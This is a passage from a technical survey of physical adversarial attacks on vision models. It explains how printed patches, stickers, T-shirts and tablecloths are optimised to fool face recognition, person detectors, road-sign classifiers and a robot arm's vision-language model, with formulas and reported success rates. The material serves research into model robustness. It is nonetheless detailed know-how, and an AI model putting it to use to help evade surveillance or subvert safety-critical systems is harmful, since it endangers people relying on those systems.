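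An attack can still fail if the simulation leaves out an important effect. When Wiyatno and Xu showed their posters on a 50-inch television, the tracker locked firmly onto the poster in 57 of 80 runs with a stationary camera, and the attack worked even at some distances and angles outside the simulated ranges. When the camera was on a drone that followed the person, the tracker locked firmly onto the poster in only 6 of 18 runs. The researchers blame motion blur, uneven light and reflections, none of which they had simulated. The drone's momentum also often brought the tracker back to the person.

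### When the transformations are unknown

An attacker may not even know what kinds of transformation to expect. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, consider this problem for attacks such as a transparent sticker on a camera lens. The perturbation $u$ must work on images the attacker has never seen, and real-world conditions alter the sticker's pattern but not the scene behind it. The model therefore receives $x + t(u)$, whereas in EOT the transformation acts on the whole image.

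Their method, RobustUAP, combines the two averages from the previous section, over images and over transformations, and adds a test of whether the result is robust enough. It works through the training images in batches:

1. Sample $n$ transformations.
2. Compute the average loss over every combination of an image in the batch and a transformation, and adjust $u$ to increase it.
3. Estimate the share of transformations under which $u$ fools the model on enough images.
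4. Repeat step 2 until that share reaches a chosen threshold, then move on to the next batch.

The number of samples comes from a standard statistical bound,

$$n \geq \frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\phi}$$

which ensures that the estimated share is within $\psi$ of the true one with probability at least $1 - \phi$. Xu and Singh set both to 0.05, which gives $n = 738$. They claim the guarantee for random noise but not for rotations and the other transformations below, where the bound's assumptions may not hold.

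They tested the method on ImageNet photographs with Inception v3. The table shows the share of random transformations under which the perturbation fooled the model on more than 60% of the images. The middle column gives results for a simpler method that runs gradient descent on sampled images and transformations without the robustness test.

| Known transformations | Ordinary universal perturbation | Gradient descent on samples | RobustUAP |
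|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | 35.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Rotation up to 5°, with scaling, contrast and brightness | 22.3% | 85.4% | 96.1% |
| Rotation up to 20° | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Rotation up to 10°, with shifts, shearing, scaling, contrast and brightness | 0.0% | 63.1% | 86.4% |

The simpler method does nearly as well as RobustUAP when the transformations are easy, but much worse when they are hard. Xu and Singh report that RobustUAP also does better when both methods run for the same time.

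For unknown transformations, they replaced the specific list with random combinations of changes to an image's frequencies, geometry and colours. They took these changes from PRIME, a method for training classifiers to cope with corrupted images. The resulting perturbation was fairly robust to everything they tried. Its score ranged from 58.3% to 90.4% across 16 kinds of transformation it had not been optimised for, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression.

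A perturbation optimised only for fog scored 95.2% under fog, against 78.8% for the general perturbation, but 3.9% under JPEG compression. On the combined transformations in the table's last row, the general perturbation scored 58.3%, against 86.4% for one designed for that combination. The size limit was the same throughout, so covering a broader range of transformations lowered the score by 16 to 28 points, far more than adding a single rotation did in Wang and colleagues' test. All these results are digital, because Xu and Singh had no equipment for printing the stickers.

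### What an average can hide

An attack with a high average success rate can still fail across a whole range of viewing angles. Suppose an attack succeeds in 83.4% of views from a circle around an object, the mean that Athalye and colleagues reported for their simulated objects. The failures might be scattered evenly around the circle, or they might fill an unbroken arc of 60°, in which case the attack would never fool a classifier whose camera was in that arc. The logarithm in EOT's objective discourages such gaps but does not rule them out.

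Wang and colleagues address this by giving more weight to the transformations under which the attack is doing badly. They divide the transformations into $K$ groups, such as rotations, crops and brightness changes, each with its own distribution $p_i$, and solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; \max_{w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim p_i}\left[f(t(x + \delta))\right] - \frac{\gamma}{2}\left\|w - \frac{\mathbf{1}}{K}\right\|_2^2$$

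Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, kept within the usual size limit, and $f$ is the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack succeeds. The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to minimise the weighted loss, while the inner maximisation puts the weight where $f$ is large.

The last term discourages unequal weights. Without it ($\gamma = 0$), all the weight would go to whichever group currently had the highest loss, and could jump between groups at every step. As $\gamma$ grows, the weights approach $1/K$ each, and the objective approaches the average over groups. That average is the EOT objective with a transformation distribution that picks each group equally often.

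The algorithm alternates between two updates. First it holds the weights fixed and moves $\delta$ one step to reduce the weighted loss. Then it holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the weights:

$$w \leftarrow \text{proj}\left(w + \beta\left[F(\delta) - \gamma\left(w - \frac{\mathbf{1}}{K}\right)\right]\right)$$

$F(\delta)$ lists the current loss of each group, $\beta$ is a step size, and the projection makes the weights non-negative and sum to one. The second update takes hardly any computation, since most of the computation goes into the gradient with respect to the image. The final weights also show which groups were hardest.

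In the two-view example, each view can be its own group. Equal weights give EOT's step along $(0.5, 2)$. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give

$$0.4\,(3, 2) + 0.6\,(-2, 2) = (0, 2)$$

which is the worst-case direction from the previous section, worth 2 in both views against 2.67 and 1.46 for the plain average. The weaker view gains 0.54 and the stronger one loses 0.67, so the mean improvement falls only from 2.06 to 2. Shifting the weights further, to 0.3 and 0.7, would overshoot: view one would then gain only 1.21, and view two 2.43.

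On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model on all six versions of an image. Learned weights raised this success rate on all four classifiers, from 55.9% to 60.0% at the least and from 56.5% to 63.6% at the most. The average gain was 5.7 percentage points. (Wang and colleagues give it as 9.39%, which is relative to the success rate with equal weights.)

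The gain came from the hard versions, as intended. On one classifier, accuracy on horizontally flipped images fell from 20.5% to 13.2%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 8.0% to 9.2%. More surprisingly, the average success rate over the six versions also rose by about one point. EOT optimises the average loss rather than the average success rate, and the loss could still be improved by making errors more confident on versions where the attack had already succeeded. The learned weights probably moved some of that wasted effort to the harder versions.

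Those six transformations were fixed, so the attacker knew exactly which images the model would receive. When Wang and colleagues applied the flips and brightness changes at random and varied the crops, the average gain fell to 2.6 points. Random variation is closer to what a physical attacker faces, though this test was still digital.

The method has two weaknesses. First, it protects against the worst group but still averages within each group. If all rotations form one group, the average can hide a narrow band of angles at which the attack always fails, so the attacker may need to split the rotations into several groups. Second, the attack may have no chance of succeeding on some groups, such as one that contains only edge-on views of a poster. The loss for such a group stays high whatever the attacker does, so its weight keeps growing even though it supplies no useful gradient. The penalty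 on unequal weights limits this growth, but removing the group would be better.

### Uneven and conflicting views

Changing the weights does not address problems with the gradients themselves. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) identify two ways simple averaging goes wrong when an attacker optimises a texture that covers a whole vehicle.

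The first problem is that distant views change only isolated texels (the texture's pixels). A renderer colours each pixel of the image by looking up a point on the texture. A nearby vehicle fills many pixels, so the renderer looks up many closely spaced points. A distant one fills few, so most texels receive no gradient.

Liang and colleagues correct this with a step they call nearest gradient calibration. Each texel without a gradient receives a copy of the gradient from the nearest texel that has one, provided that texel lies within a set radius. If none does, the gradient stays at zero. An update from a distant view then changes small continuous areas of the surface, much as an update from a close view does.

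The second problem concerns angles. Similar views produce nearly the same gradient, so their shared direction dominates the average, while gradients from very different views may cancel. Liang and colleagues sort the views in each batch by loss, starting with the one where the attack is doing worst. They keep the first gradient as it is, and from each later gradient $g_i$ they subtract whatever overlaps with those already processed:

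$$g_i^{\perp} = g_i - \sum_{j<i} \frac{g_i \cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\|g_j^{\perp}\|^2}\, g_j^{\perp}$$

They then average the results. In the two-view example, suppose the attack is doing worse in view two. View two's gradient, $(-2, 2)$, stays the same. View one's gradient partly opposes it, and removing the opposing part changes $(3, 2)$ to $(2.5, 2.5)$. The average is now $(0.25, 2.25)$, and a step of length one improves view one by 2.32 and view two by 1.77. These gains lie between those of the plain average and the worst-case step. The order matters, because starting with view one instead would give gains of 2.86 and 1.25, which are less even than EOT's.

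After this correction, ten almost identical views together count for little more than one. That helps if they were sampled close together by chance. But an attacker may have sampled that angle often because the camera is likely to be there, and the correction then discards much of this information.

Liang and colleagues report that, in simulated driving scenes, their method improved attack success (evading the detector) over earlier methods by an average of 13.46% across distances and 11.03% across angles. These figures compare the complete method with other attacks, so they don't show how much each correction contributes.

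### Choosing an objective

An average suits an attacker who gets many attempts. If a car takes a majority vote over the frames it captures, as Lu and colleagues suggested, the attack has to succeed in most frames but can fail throughout a band of angles. An average is also safer when the attacker has good estimates of how likely each view is, or isn't sure the attack can succeed from every view in the range.

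A worst-case objective makes more sense when the attack's success depends on one photograph from a position the attacker can't choose, provided an attack is possible from every position. It also suits a researcher who wants to know whether a single object could fool a system from every direction. RobustUAP's threshold falls between the average and worst-case objectives. It sets the share of transformations under which the attack must work and allows complete failure under the rest, which suits an attacker who needs a certain level of reliability and doesn't mind where the failures occur.

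With any of these objectives, researchers can check for blind spots by reporting success separately for each band of distance and angle. An attack could succeed 83% of the time overall and still fail at every angle within a 60° arc.

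## Geometric models for flat, curved and flexible printed surfaces

To optimise a printed patch, an attacker has to predict how it would look in a photograph of the scene. At each step, they take an image, warp the flat patch to the shape it would have there, and paste it in. If $\delta$ is the patch, $W$ the warp, and $M$ a mask with ones where the warped patch lies and zeros elsewhere, the model receives

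$$\tilde{x} = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot W(\delta)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. EOT treats $W$ as one more random transformation and draws a new one for each view. The right formula for $W$ depends on whether the surface is flat, curved or flexible.

### Flat surfaces

The simplest warp is an affine map, which has six parameters. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, built it into a neural network layer that attackers have since borrowed. For each pixel $(x^t, y^t)$ of the output, the layer computes a location $(x^s, y^s)$ in the source:

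$$x^s = \theta_1 x^t + \theta_2 y^t + \theta_3, \qquad y^s = \theta_4 x^t + \theta_5 y^t + \theta_6$$

The parameters $\theta_3$ and $\theta_6$ shift the patch, and the other four rotate, scale and shear it. The map goes from the finished image to the patch because a map in the other direction could leave some pixels of the finished image without a value, as *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) explains.

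An affine map keeps parallel lines parallel, so it can turn a square into any parallelogram but never into a trapezium. In a photograph taken from an angle, though, the nearer side of a flat sign looks longer than the farther side. Capturing this takes a homography, which maps a patch point $(u, v)$ to an image point $(x, y)$ using a 3-by-3 matrix:

$$x = \frac{h_{11}u + h_{12}v + h_{13}}{h_{31}u + h_{32}v + h_{33}}, \qquad y = \frac{h_{21}u + h_{22}v + h_{23}}{h_{31}u + h_{32}v + h_{33}}$$

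Multiplying all nine matrix entries by the same nonzero number leaves the map unchanged, so only eight are free. Each known point gives two equations, so the positions of the patch's four corners are enough to determine the matrix up to scale. If $h_{31}$ and $h_{32}$ are zero, the denominator is constant and the map is affine.

A flat surface needs the two extra parameters of a homography when one side is much closer to the camera than the other. If a stop sign 76 cm wide is turned 60° away from a camera 5 feet away, one side is about 1.2 m from the camera and the other 1.85 m, so the nearer side looks 55% longer. At 40 feet the difference is under 6%, and an affine map is a good approximation.

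### Resampling the patch

The location that the map returns usually falls between pixels, so the attacker needs a rule for reading a colour there. The crudest rule copies the nearest pixel. Bilinear interpolation, the usual choice, takes a weighted average of the four nearest:

$$V = \sum_{n,m} U_{nm} \max(0, 1 - |x^s - m|)\,\max(0, 1 - |y^s - n|)$$

$U_{nm}$ is the patch's value in row $n$ and column $m$. For a location a quarter of the way from one column to the next and halfway between two rows, the two values in the nearer column each have weight 0.375 and the two in the farther column each have weight 0.125. The gradient is divided among the four values in the same proportions.

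With the nearest-pixel rule, the attacker can still optimise the patch's colours but not its position, because a tiny shift usually leaves every output value unchanged. Bilinear interpolation also gives a gradient for the position. In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) used this gradient to position a sticker on a hat. The sticker was meant to stop the face-recognition system ArcFace from recognising the wearer. It always moved down towards the eyes during optimisation, so in their tests people wore the hat as low as possible.

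Bilinear interpolation works poorly when the patch has to shrink a lot. If it shrinks by a factor of four in each direction, every output pixel covers 16 patch pixels but is computed from at most four of them, so at least 12 get no gradient in that view. Jaderberg and colleagues warn that this kind of shrinking can also cause aliasing, in which fine detail turns into false coarse patterns. A camera would average all 16 pixels, so an attack can come to depend on detail that no photograph would contain. Averaging neighbouring patch pixels before shrinking corrects the simulated image. Random shifts don't, although they spread the gradient over all the patch's pixels across many steps.

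The gradient for the patch's position also gets worse. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) replaces this gradient with one estimated from eight random samples around each point, spaced more widely when the image is being shrunk.

Komkov and Petiushko found that it also matters whether the sticker is added before or after the image is shrunk. ArcFace shrinks each face to 112 by 112 pixels, which blends the colours at the sticker's edge with the skin and hat around it. To reproduce this blending in the simulation, they pasted the sticker into a 600-by-600-pixel photograph and then shrank the whole picture.

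### Stickers that bend

A hat is curved, and neither of the flat maps can reproduce the way a sticker bends around it. Komkov and Petiushko approximated the bend with a parabola. With the origin at the sticker's centre, the bent surface is $z = a x'^2$, where $x'$ is a point's sideways position after bending, $z$ its depth, and $a$ sets how sharp the bend is. Paper bends but hardly stretches, so the distance along the curve has to equal the distance $x$ on the flat sticker. To the right of the centre, this gives

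$$x = a\left[x'\sqrt{x'^2 + \frac{1}{4a^2}} + \frac{1}{4a^2}\ln\left(x' + \sqrt{x'^2 + \frac{1}{4a^2}}\right) - \frac{1}{4a^2}\ln\frac{1}{2a}\right]$$

and the left side mirrors it. (The paper prints the formula with $x$ and $x'$ exchanged, which would lengthen the sticker.) This is also the direction that resampling needs, since it starts from a point on the bent surface and looks up the matching point on the flat patch.

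Suppose $a = 0.5$ and the sticker's edge is one unit from its centre. After bending, the edge is 0.89 units to the side of the centre and 0.40 units behind it. Seen from the front, a column of pixels at the centre keeps its full width and one at the edge looks about a quarter narrower, whereas an affine map would narrow every column equally.

The next step is to tilt the bent sticker to match the slope of the hat and project it onto the photograph. Komkov and Petiushko photographed each person with a blank white sticker on the hat to estimate the bend and tilt. They then varied both slightly during the optimisation because they couldn't measure them exactly.

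Komkov and Petiushko tested the stickers on ten people. ArcFace scores how similar two photographs of a face are, and they count as a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The thresholds that Komkov and Petiushko cite range from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches the user will tolerate. With the sticker on, nine of the ten people scored no more than 0.2 against their own reference photograph. In most cases the sticker lowered the score by more than 0.5, compared with the same hat without it. Four of the people then posed with their heads tilted or turned and in different light. Their scores rose somewhat, especially when they leaned back and less of the sticker was visible, but the attack still worked.

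The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) credits the bending step with making the attack more robust to changes in viewing angle and head pose. This is plausible, but Komkov and Petiushko did not test a sticker optimised without the bend, so their results don't show how much it helped. The survey also describes a later attack that bends and rotates face stickers in a similar way.

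### Cloth

A parabola has one parameter, which is far too few for a shirt that wrinkles differently with every movement. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, used a thin-plate spline, a formula that moves a set of control points to given positions and shifts everything between them smoothly. The horizontal displacement of a pixel at $p = (\phi, \psi)$ is

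$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(\|\hat{p}_i - p\|), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ are the control points. The first three terms form an affine map and the sum adds the bending. A second set of coefficients gives the vertical displacement.

An attacker who knows where the control points are in two video frames can find the coefficients by solving linear equations. One equation per control point requires the displacement there to match the measured one, and three more prevent the bending terms from duplicating the affine part. With 128 control points, there are 131 equations for each direction.

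Xu and colleagues measured the control points by printing a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filming people walking in it. Camera calibration software then found the corners of the squares, in a grid of 8 by 16. The software sometimes missed a few corners, so to match those in one frame with those in another, the researchers marked four points on the shirt by hand, used them to align the frames with a perspective transformation, and paired each corner with its nearest neighbour in the other frame. Each pair of frames gave them one real deformation of the shirt, which they could apply to any pattern.

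The researchers filmed 40 videos of five to ten seconds each and, according to the paper's appendix, set ten of them aside for digital tests. During optimisation they combined the measured deformations with random changes in scale, brightness and contrast, as well as blur and a learned model of how the printed colours would look. The goal was to stop a detector from finding the wearer. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found the person in ordinary clothes nearby.

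For comparison, they optimised an "affine" pattern in the same way but without the spline. They also ran, on their own training videos, the code of an earlier attack designed for a patch on flat cardboard. They then printed all three patterns on white T-shirts and filmed people walking in them. The figures below are the shares of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| Detector and test | Cardboard patch | Affine | Spline |
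|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, digital | 24% | 48% | 74% |
| YOLOv2, physical | 18% | 37% | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN, digital | 22% | 34% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN, physical | 14% | 26% | 47% |

The digital test is probably biased toward the spline, since the same technique simulated the moving cloth in both training and testing. The physical test doesn't have this bias, and the spline still added about 20 points against both detectors. The spline has the clearest evidence of the geometric models in this section.

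The spline's advantage depended on the conditions. Against YOLOv2, the spline version led by 25 points indoors (64% to 39%) but only 11 outdoors (47% to 36%), where changes in light probably limited both versions. In a separate test of postures, it led by 26 points when the wearer crouched and 6 when they sat, because sitting hid much of the pattern. The attack worked well up to an angle of about 20° and a distance of 4 m, but its success dropped sharply at 30°, again because part of the pattern was hidden. A spline only moves pixels, so it doesn't model one fold of cloth hiding another or the shadows inside a wrinkle. Attackers who need those effects have to model the surface in three dimensions.

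### Photographs in place of simulated views

An attacker can also avoid much of this modelling by photographing the real object under many conditions. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did this for road signs. They argued that simulated transformations such as those of Athalye and colleagues can miss subtle physical effects. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, solves

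$$\arg\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\left[J(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)), y^*)\right]$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The third is the classifier's average loss for the attacker's chosen class $y^*$. Each $x_i$ is an image of the sign. Some are photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light, and others are synthetic variations with random crops, brightness changes and spatial transformations. $T_i$ aligns the perturbation with the sign in each image, so if the sign is rotated, the perturbation rotates with it.

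The mask $M_x$ confines the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign. To choose them, Eykholt and colleagues first optimised a perturbation over the whole sign with an $L_1$ penalty, which reduces the perturbation to zero at most pixels and concentrates it where the classifier is most vulnerable. They then placed sticker shapes over those areas by eye and optimised again with an $L_2$ penalty. They never released code for finding the positions, so *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) reused the published positions for stop signs.

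The laboratory tests used photographs of each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and up to 60° off-centre. The drive-by tests used every tenth frame of video filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 mph. The target class was a speed limit sign. One classifier was trained on American road signs and the other mainly on German ones.

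| Perturbation on a stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sign poster | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Some failures occurred at less extreme views. Four of the graffiti stickers' five failures came at 5 feet, the closest distance. The stickers for the German classifier worked at 5 feet and 60° but failed at 10 and 15 feet when the camera was only 15° off-centre. With 15 photographs per sign, though, each failure raises the failure rate by almost 7 percentage points.

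Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every test image by hand to match the images used in the optimisation. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the targeted success rate of the black and white stickers fell from 100% to 70% on the American classifier and from 80% to 60% on the German one. The American classifier still gave a wrong answer in 90% of cases, and the German one in 100%.

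Using photographs takes more work than sampling transformations. Someone has to photograph the object, or a copy of it, at every relevant distance and angle and in every relevant kind of light, and start again for a different object. The images contain real shadows, reflections and sensor noise without any modelling, but only for the clean sign. The stickers are still digital during the optimisation, so the attacker has to predict how they will look and where they will appear.

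Sampled transformations provide unlimited new views but include only the effects that the attacker thought of. A fixed set of photographs has gaps between the recorded conditions, and a perturbation can overfit to it. Eykholt and colleagues fill some of those gaps with synthetic variations. They report no test of stickers optimised on synthetic variations alone, so the benefit of the real photographs is unknown. Xu and colleagues' checkerboard is a useful compromise because, although filming is laborious, the recorded deformations can be combined freely with random changes in scale and light.

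### A patch on a robot's table

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, designed flat patches for a table in front of a robot arm. The robot's model takes camera images and a written instruction, produces an intermediate reasoning step, such as a box around the object to pick up, and then produces the movements. The patch was meant to corrupt that reasoning so that a robot told to pick up a carrot would pick up a knife instead.

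Modelling a nearby table seen at an angle requires a homography. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can measure it for the particular camera and table and calibrate the printed colours. They pass the patch through the colour model, map it onto the table with the homography, and optimise the patch with EOT.

In the first physical test, a 20 cm square patch lay flat and uncovered on the table. The patch changed the reasoning in at least one step in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 5. The attack has to keep working as the arm moves, so a patch that fools the model in some frames may still fail overall. Huang and colleagues attribute failures partly to large arm movements, which produced images unlike those used in the optimisation. In several cases the model also drew its box around the patch instead of the knife.

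They then enlarged the patch to 57 by 43 cm, used it as a tablecloth and put objects on it. One version succeeded in 19 of 50 trials, and another, optimised to look more natural, in 17. The paper reports no trials without the homography or without EOT, so it is unclear how much either contributed.

Neither a homography nor a bending model accounts for objects on top of a patch. In simulation, covering 10% of the patch at its centre reduced the attack's success rate against the same robot model to zero, and covering 10% at the edge reduced it to 8.6%. The tablecloth did much better, perhaps because it was about six times as large. Huang and colleagues suggest adding random occlusions to the transformations during optimisation.

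## Restricting a perturbation to colours a printer can reproduce

A patch correctly placed in the photograph can still fail because its colours are wrong. A gamut is the set of colours that a given printer, ink and material can reproduce. Ordinary optimisation lets each pixel take any RGB value, so it often produces colours outside the gamut, and the printed patch then differs from the one that fooled the model.

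### Why prints and screens differ

A screen combines red, green and blue light, while ink removes part of the light that the paper would otherwise reflect. In *RGB colour printing and halftoning for the reproduction of structural colour images*, Parraman, Klein and colleagues describe how commercial printers vary the size of tiny dots of cyan, magenta, yellow and black, which the eye blends into intermediate shades.

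At any point, each of the three coloured inks is either present or absent, which gives eight combinations: white paper, cyan, magenta, yellow, red, green, blue and black. Parraman and colleagues list these as the primary colours of print, following Hans Neugebauer. Every printed colour is roughly a blend of these eight, so no print can be more vivid than the most vivid blend. Printed green, for example, is cyan over yellow. Both inks also absorb a little green light, so it looks darker and duller than a screen's pure green.

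When a file contains a colour outside the printer's gamut, colour-management software replaces it with one on the gamut's boundary. Two vivid greens that differ in the file may therefore print as the same colour, which removes any part of the perturbation that depended on the difference between them.

Athalye and colleagues measured colour differences by distance in LAB instead of RGB. CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look, refines the LAB distance by correcting for lightness, saturation and hue, because even LAB exaggerates differences between vivid colours. For the same RGB distance, adding 50 levels of red (out of 255) to black gives a CIEDE2000 difference of about 20, while adding the same amount to a screen's pure green gives less than 1, which few people would notice.

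### The non-printability score

Sharif and colleagues introduced the non-printability score (NPS) in 2016, in an attack on face recognition that used printed eyeglass frames, as Shrestha and colleagues recount. To find out which colours they could print, they printed a palette of evenly spaced colours that covered a fifth of the RGB space, photographed it and recorded the colours in the photograph. This gave at least 10,000 colours, too many to compare with every pixel at every step, so they reduced the list to 30 representative ones. For a pixel $\hat{p}$ and a list $P$, the original score is

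$$\text{NPS}(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

and the score of a whole perturbation is the sum over its pixels. The product is zero if the pixel exactly matches any colour on the list.

Later attacks mostly use a different formula under the same name. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a cardboard patch to hide people from a detector, and added up each pixel's distance to its nearest printable colour:

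$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p_{patch}} \min_{c \in C} |p_{patch} - c|$$

Suppose the list contains only a red (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and a yellow (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), and the pixel is orange (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). The pixel is 0.3 from the red and 0.5 from the yellow.

| Pixel and list | Original score (product) | Later score (nearest colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Orange pixel, two colours | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Pixel moved 0.1 towards red | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.2 |
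| Orange pixel, third colour added 0.5 away | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 | 0.3 |

Moving towards the red lowers the product by only a fifth, because the pixel also gets further from the yellow. A bigger problem, shown in the last row, is that adding a third colour halves the product even though the pixel is no closer to any printable colour. With 30 colours, each 0.5 away, the product is about one billionth and its gradient is close to zero. The later score is still 0.5, and its gradient moves the pixel towards the nearest colour at full strength.

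Other papers define NPS differently, so its values are hard to compare between papers. Wei and colleagues square the distances, which puts more pressure on colours far from the list and less on those close to it. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) divides the total by the number of pixels, so that a larger patch doesn't automatically receive a larger penalty. In *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2022) score the coloured triangles on the surface of a 3D vehicle model instead of pixels.

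A short list also penalises some colours that the printer can reproduce. For example, a blend halfway between two listed colours may print well but score poorly. *DOEPatch* (2023) uses a 30-colour list for patches on white cotton T-shirts. It compares the range of hues before and after printing, and credits the score with greatly reducing the colour loss. But a vivid red and a dull red can have the same hue, so this comparison can miss the loss of saturation that printing usually causes.

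### Penalties and hard rules

Thys and colleagues add the score to the attack's other goals:

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

Here $L_{obj}$ is the detector's highest confidence that the image contains an object, $L_{tv}$ penalises noisy patterns, and the attacker sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trial and error. With a penalty, the optimiser can pass through unprintable colours on the way to a better pattern, and can keep one if it helps the attack enough. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes the colours as moving gradually towards the list, but they are not guaranteed to reach it.

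A hard projection guarantees that every pixel is printable by replacing its colour with the nearest printable one, but it makes the optimisation harder. If an orange pixel snaps to red, a small change to the orange still gives the same red. The gradient through the nearest-colour rule is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it gives the optimiser no information about the effect of changing the pixel to yellow. If the attacker instead takes a small step and then snaps the stored colour back, the pixel may return to red every time and never reach yellow.

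A common remedy is to snap the colours when computing the model's output but ignore the snapping when computing the gradient. Shrestha and colleagues do this and also add penalties that guide the colours towards the list. One is a soft minimum over the CIEDE2000 distances $\Delta E_k$ to each listed colour, averaged over the pixels:

$$L_{ink} = -\frac{\beta}{\Delta_{ref}} \log \sum_k \exp(-\Delta E_k / \beta), \qquad \beta = 0.25$$

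The soft minimum can pull a pixel towards two colours, whereas a hard minimum pulls it towards only the nearest. If the two nearest colours are 3.0 and 3.2 units away, they receive 69% and 31% of the weight. At 3.0 and 4.0 units, the split is 98% to 2%, so the softening matters only where a pixel is almost equally far from two colours.

Ignoring the snapping can still mislead the optimiser. Shrestha and colleagues instead gave every region of the design a score for each available colour, and the region shows the colour with the highest score. The gradient adjusts all the scores, including those of colours not currently in use. This worked much better on four fixed images but made almost no difference on new ones (13.9% success, against 13.6% without it). It may have mattered more for UPerNet-Swin-T, a model that labels each pixel of an image. The first attack on that model succeeded in only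 0.5% of cases, about as often as an ordinary decal. The rate rose to 5.9% after the researchers changed both the colour method and the loss. The first result could therefore have been mistaken for robustness in the model, when the optimisation had failed.

### Measuring one printer's gamut

Shrestha and colleagues designed the rooftop decal from the first section to study these constraints. They criticise earlier work for using generic colour lists, although Sharif and colleagues printed and photographed their own.

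They printed a chart of 216 colours with the printer and material they planned to use, scanned it, and straightened the scan using markers in the corners. The median difference between the requested colour and the printed one was 14.4 CIEDE2000 units, and for one colour in twenty it was about 25 or more. Average saturation, measured as distance from grey in LAB, fell 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7.

They then optimised two kinds of decal. One could use colours from a uniform RGB cube, the usual default, and the other could use only colours from the measured gamut, which their software had reduced to eight. They kept all seventeen other recorded settings the same, including the size of the decal, the number of steps and the training images. The median distance from the decal's colours to the nearest printable colour was 8.0 units with the cube and zero with the measured gamut.

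While optimising the decals, the researchers had white-box access to SegFormer-B0, which labels every pixel, and RetinaNet, a detector. They tested the decals on eleven models. Six were closed-set segmentation models, which assign each pixel to one of a fixed list of classes, and four were detectors. The other was CLIPSeg, an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which looks for whatever the user describes in words. They ran CLIPSeg with three descriptions, so there were thirteen test conditions. All the test images were simulated aerial views of three vehicles not used in the optimisation. They counted an attack as successful if the model missed a vehicle that it had found without the decal.

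Any object on a roof can hide part of a vehicle, so the experiment also included an ordinary, unoptimised cargo marking of the same size. The table gives success rates averaged over three optimisation runs with different random seeds. The last column shows whether all three runs with one palette did better than all three with the other.

| Model | Ordinary marking | Colour cube | Measured gamut | Change (points) | Clear separation |
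|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% | +12.0 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% | +4.1 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | +0.5 | Yes |
| FCN-R50 | 1.2% | 18.7% | 21.3% | +2.5 | No |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | +1.0 | No |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | −0.3 | No |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% | −12.0 | Yes |
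| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 37.0% | 53.6% | 41.4% | −12.2 | Yes |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% | −1.8 | Yes |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% | −1.0 | Yes |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | −0.7 | Barely |
| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% | −0.2 | No |

With its third description, "a vehicle seen from above", CLIPSeg found no vehicles even without a decal, so there was nothing to attack.

Restricting the colours raised the success rate on three of the six closed-set segmentation models and lowered it on CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors. In the first run, the measured gamut gave a higher success rate on all six closed-set models. Repeating the runs left three of those results unresolved, including one that reversed direction.

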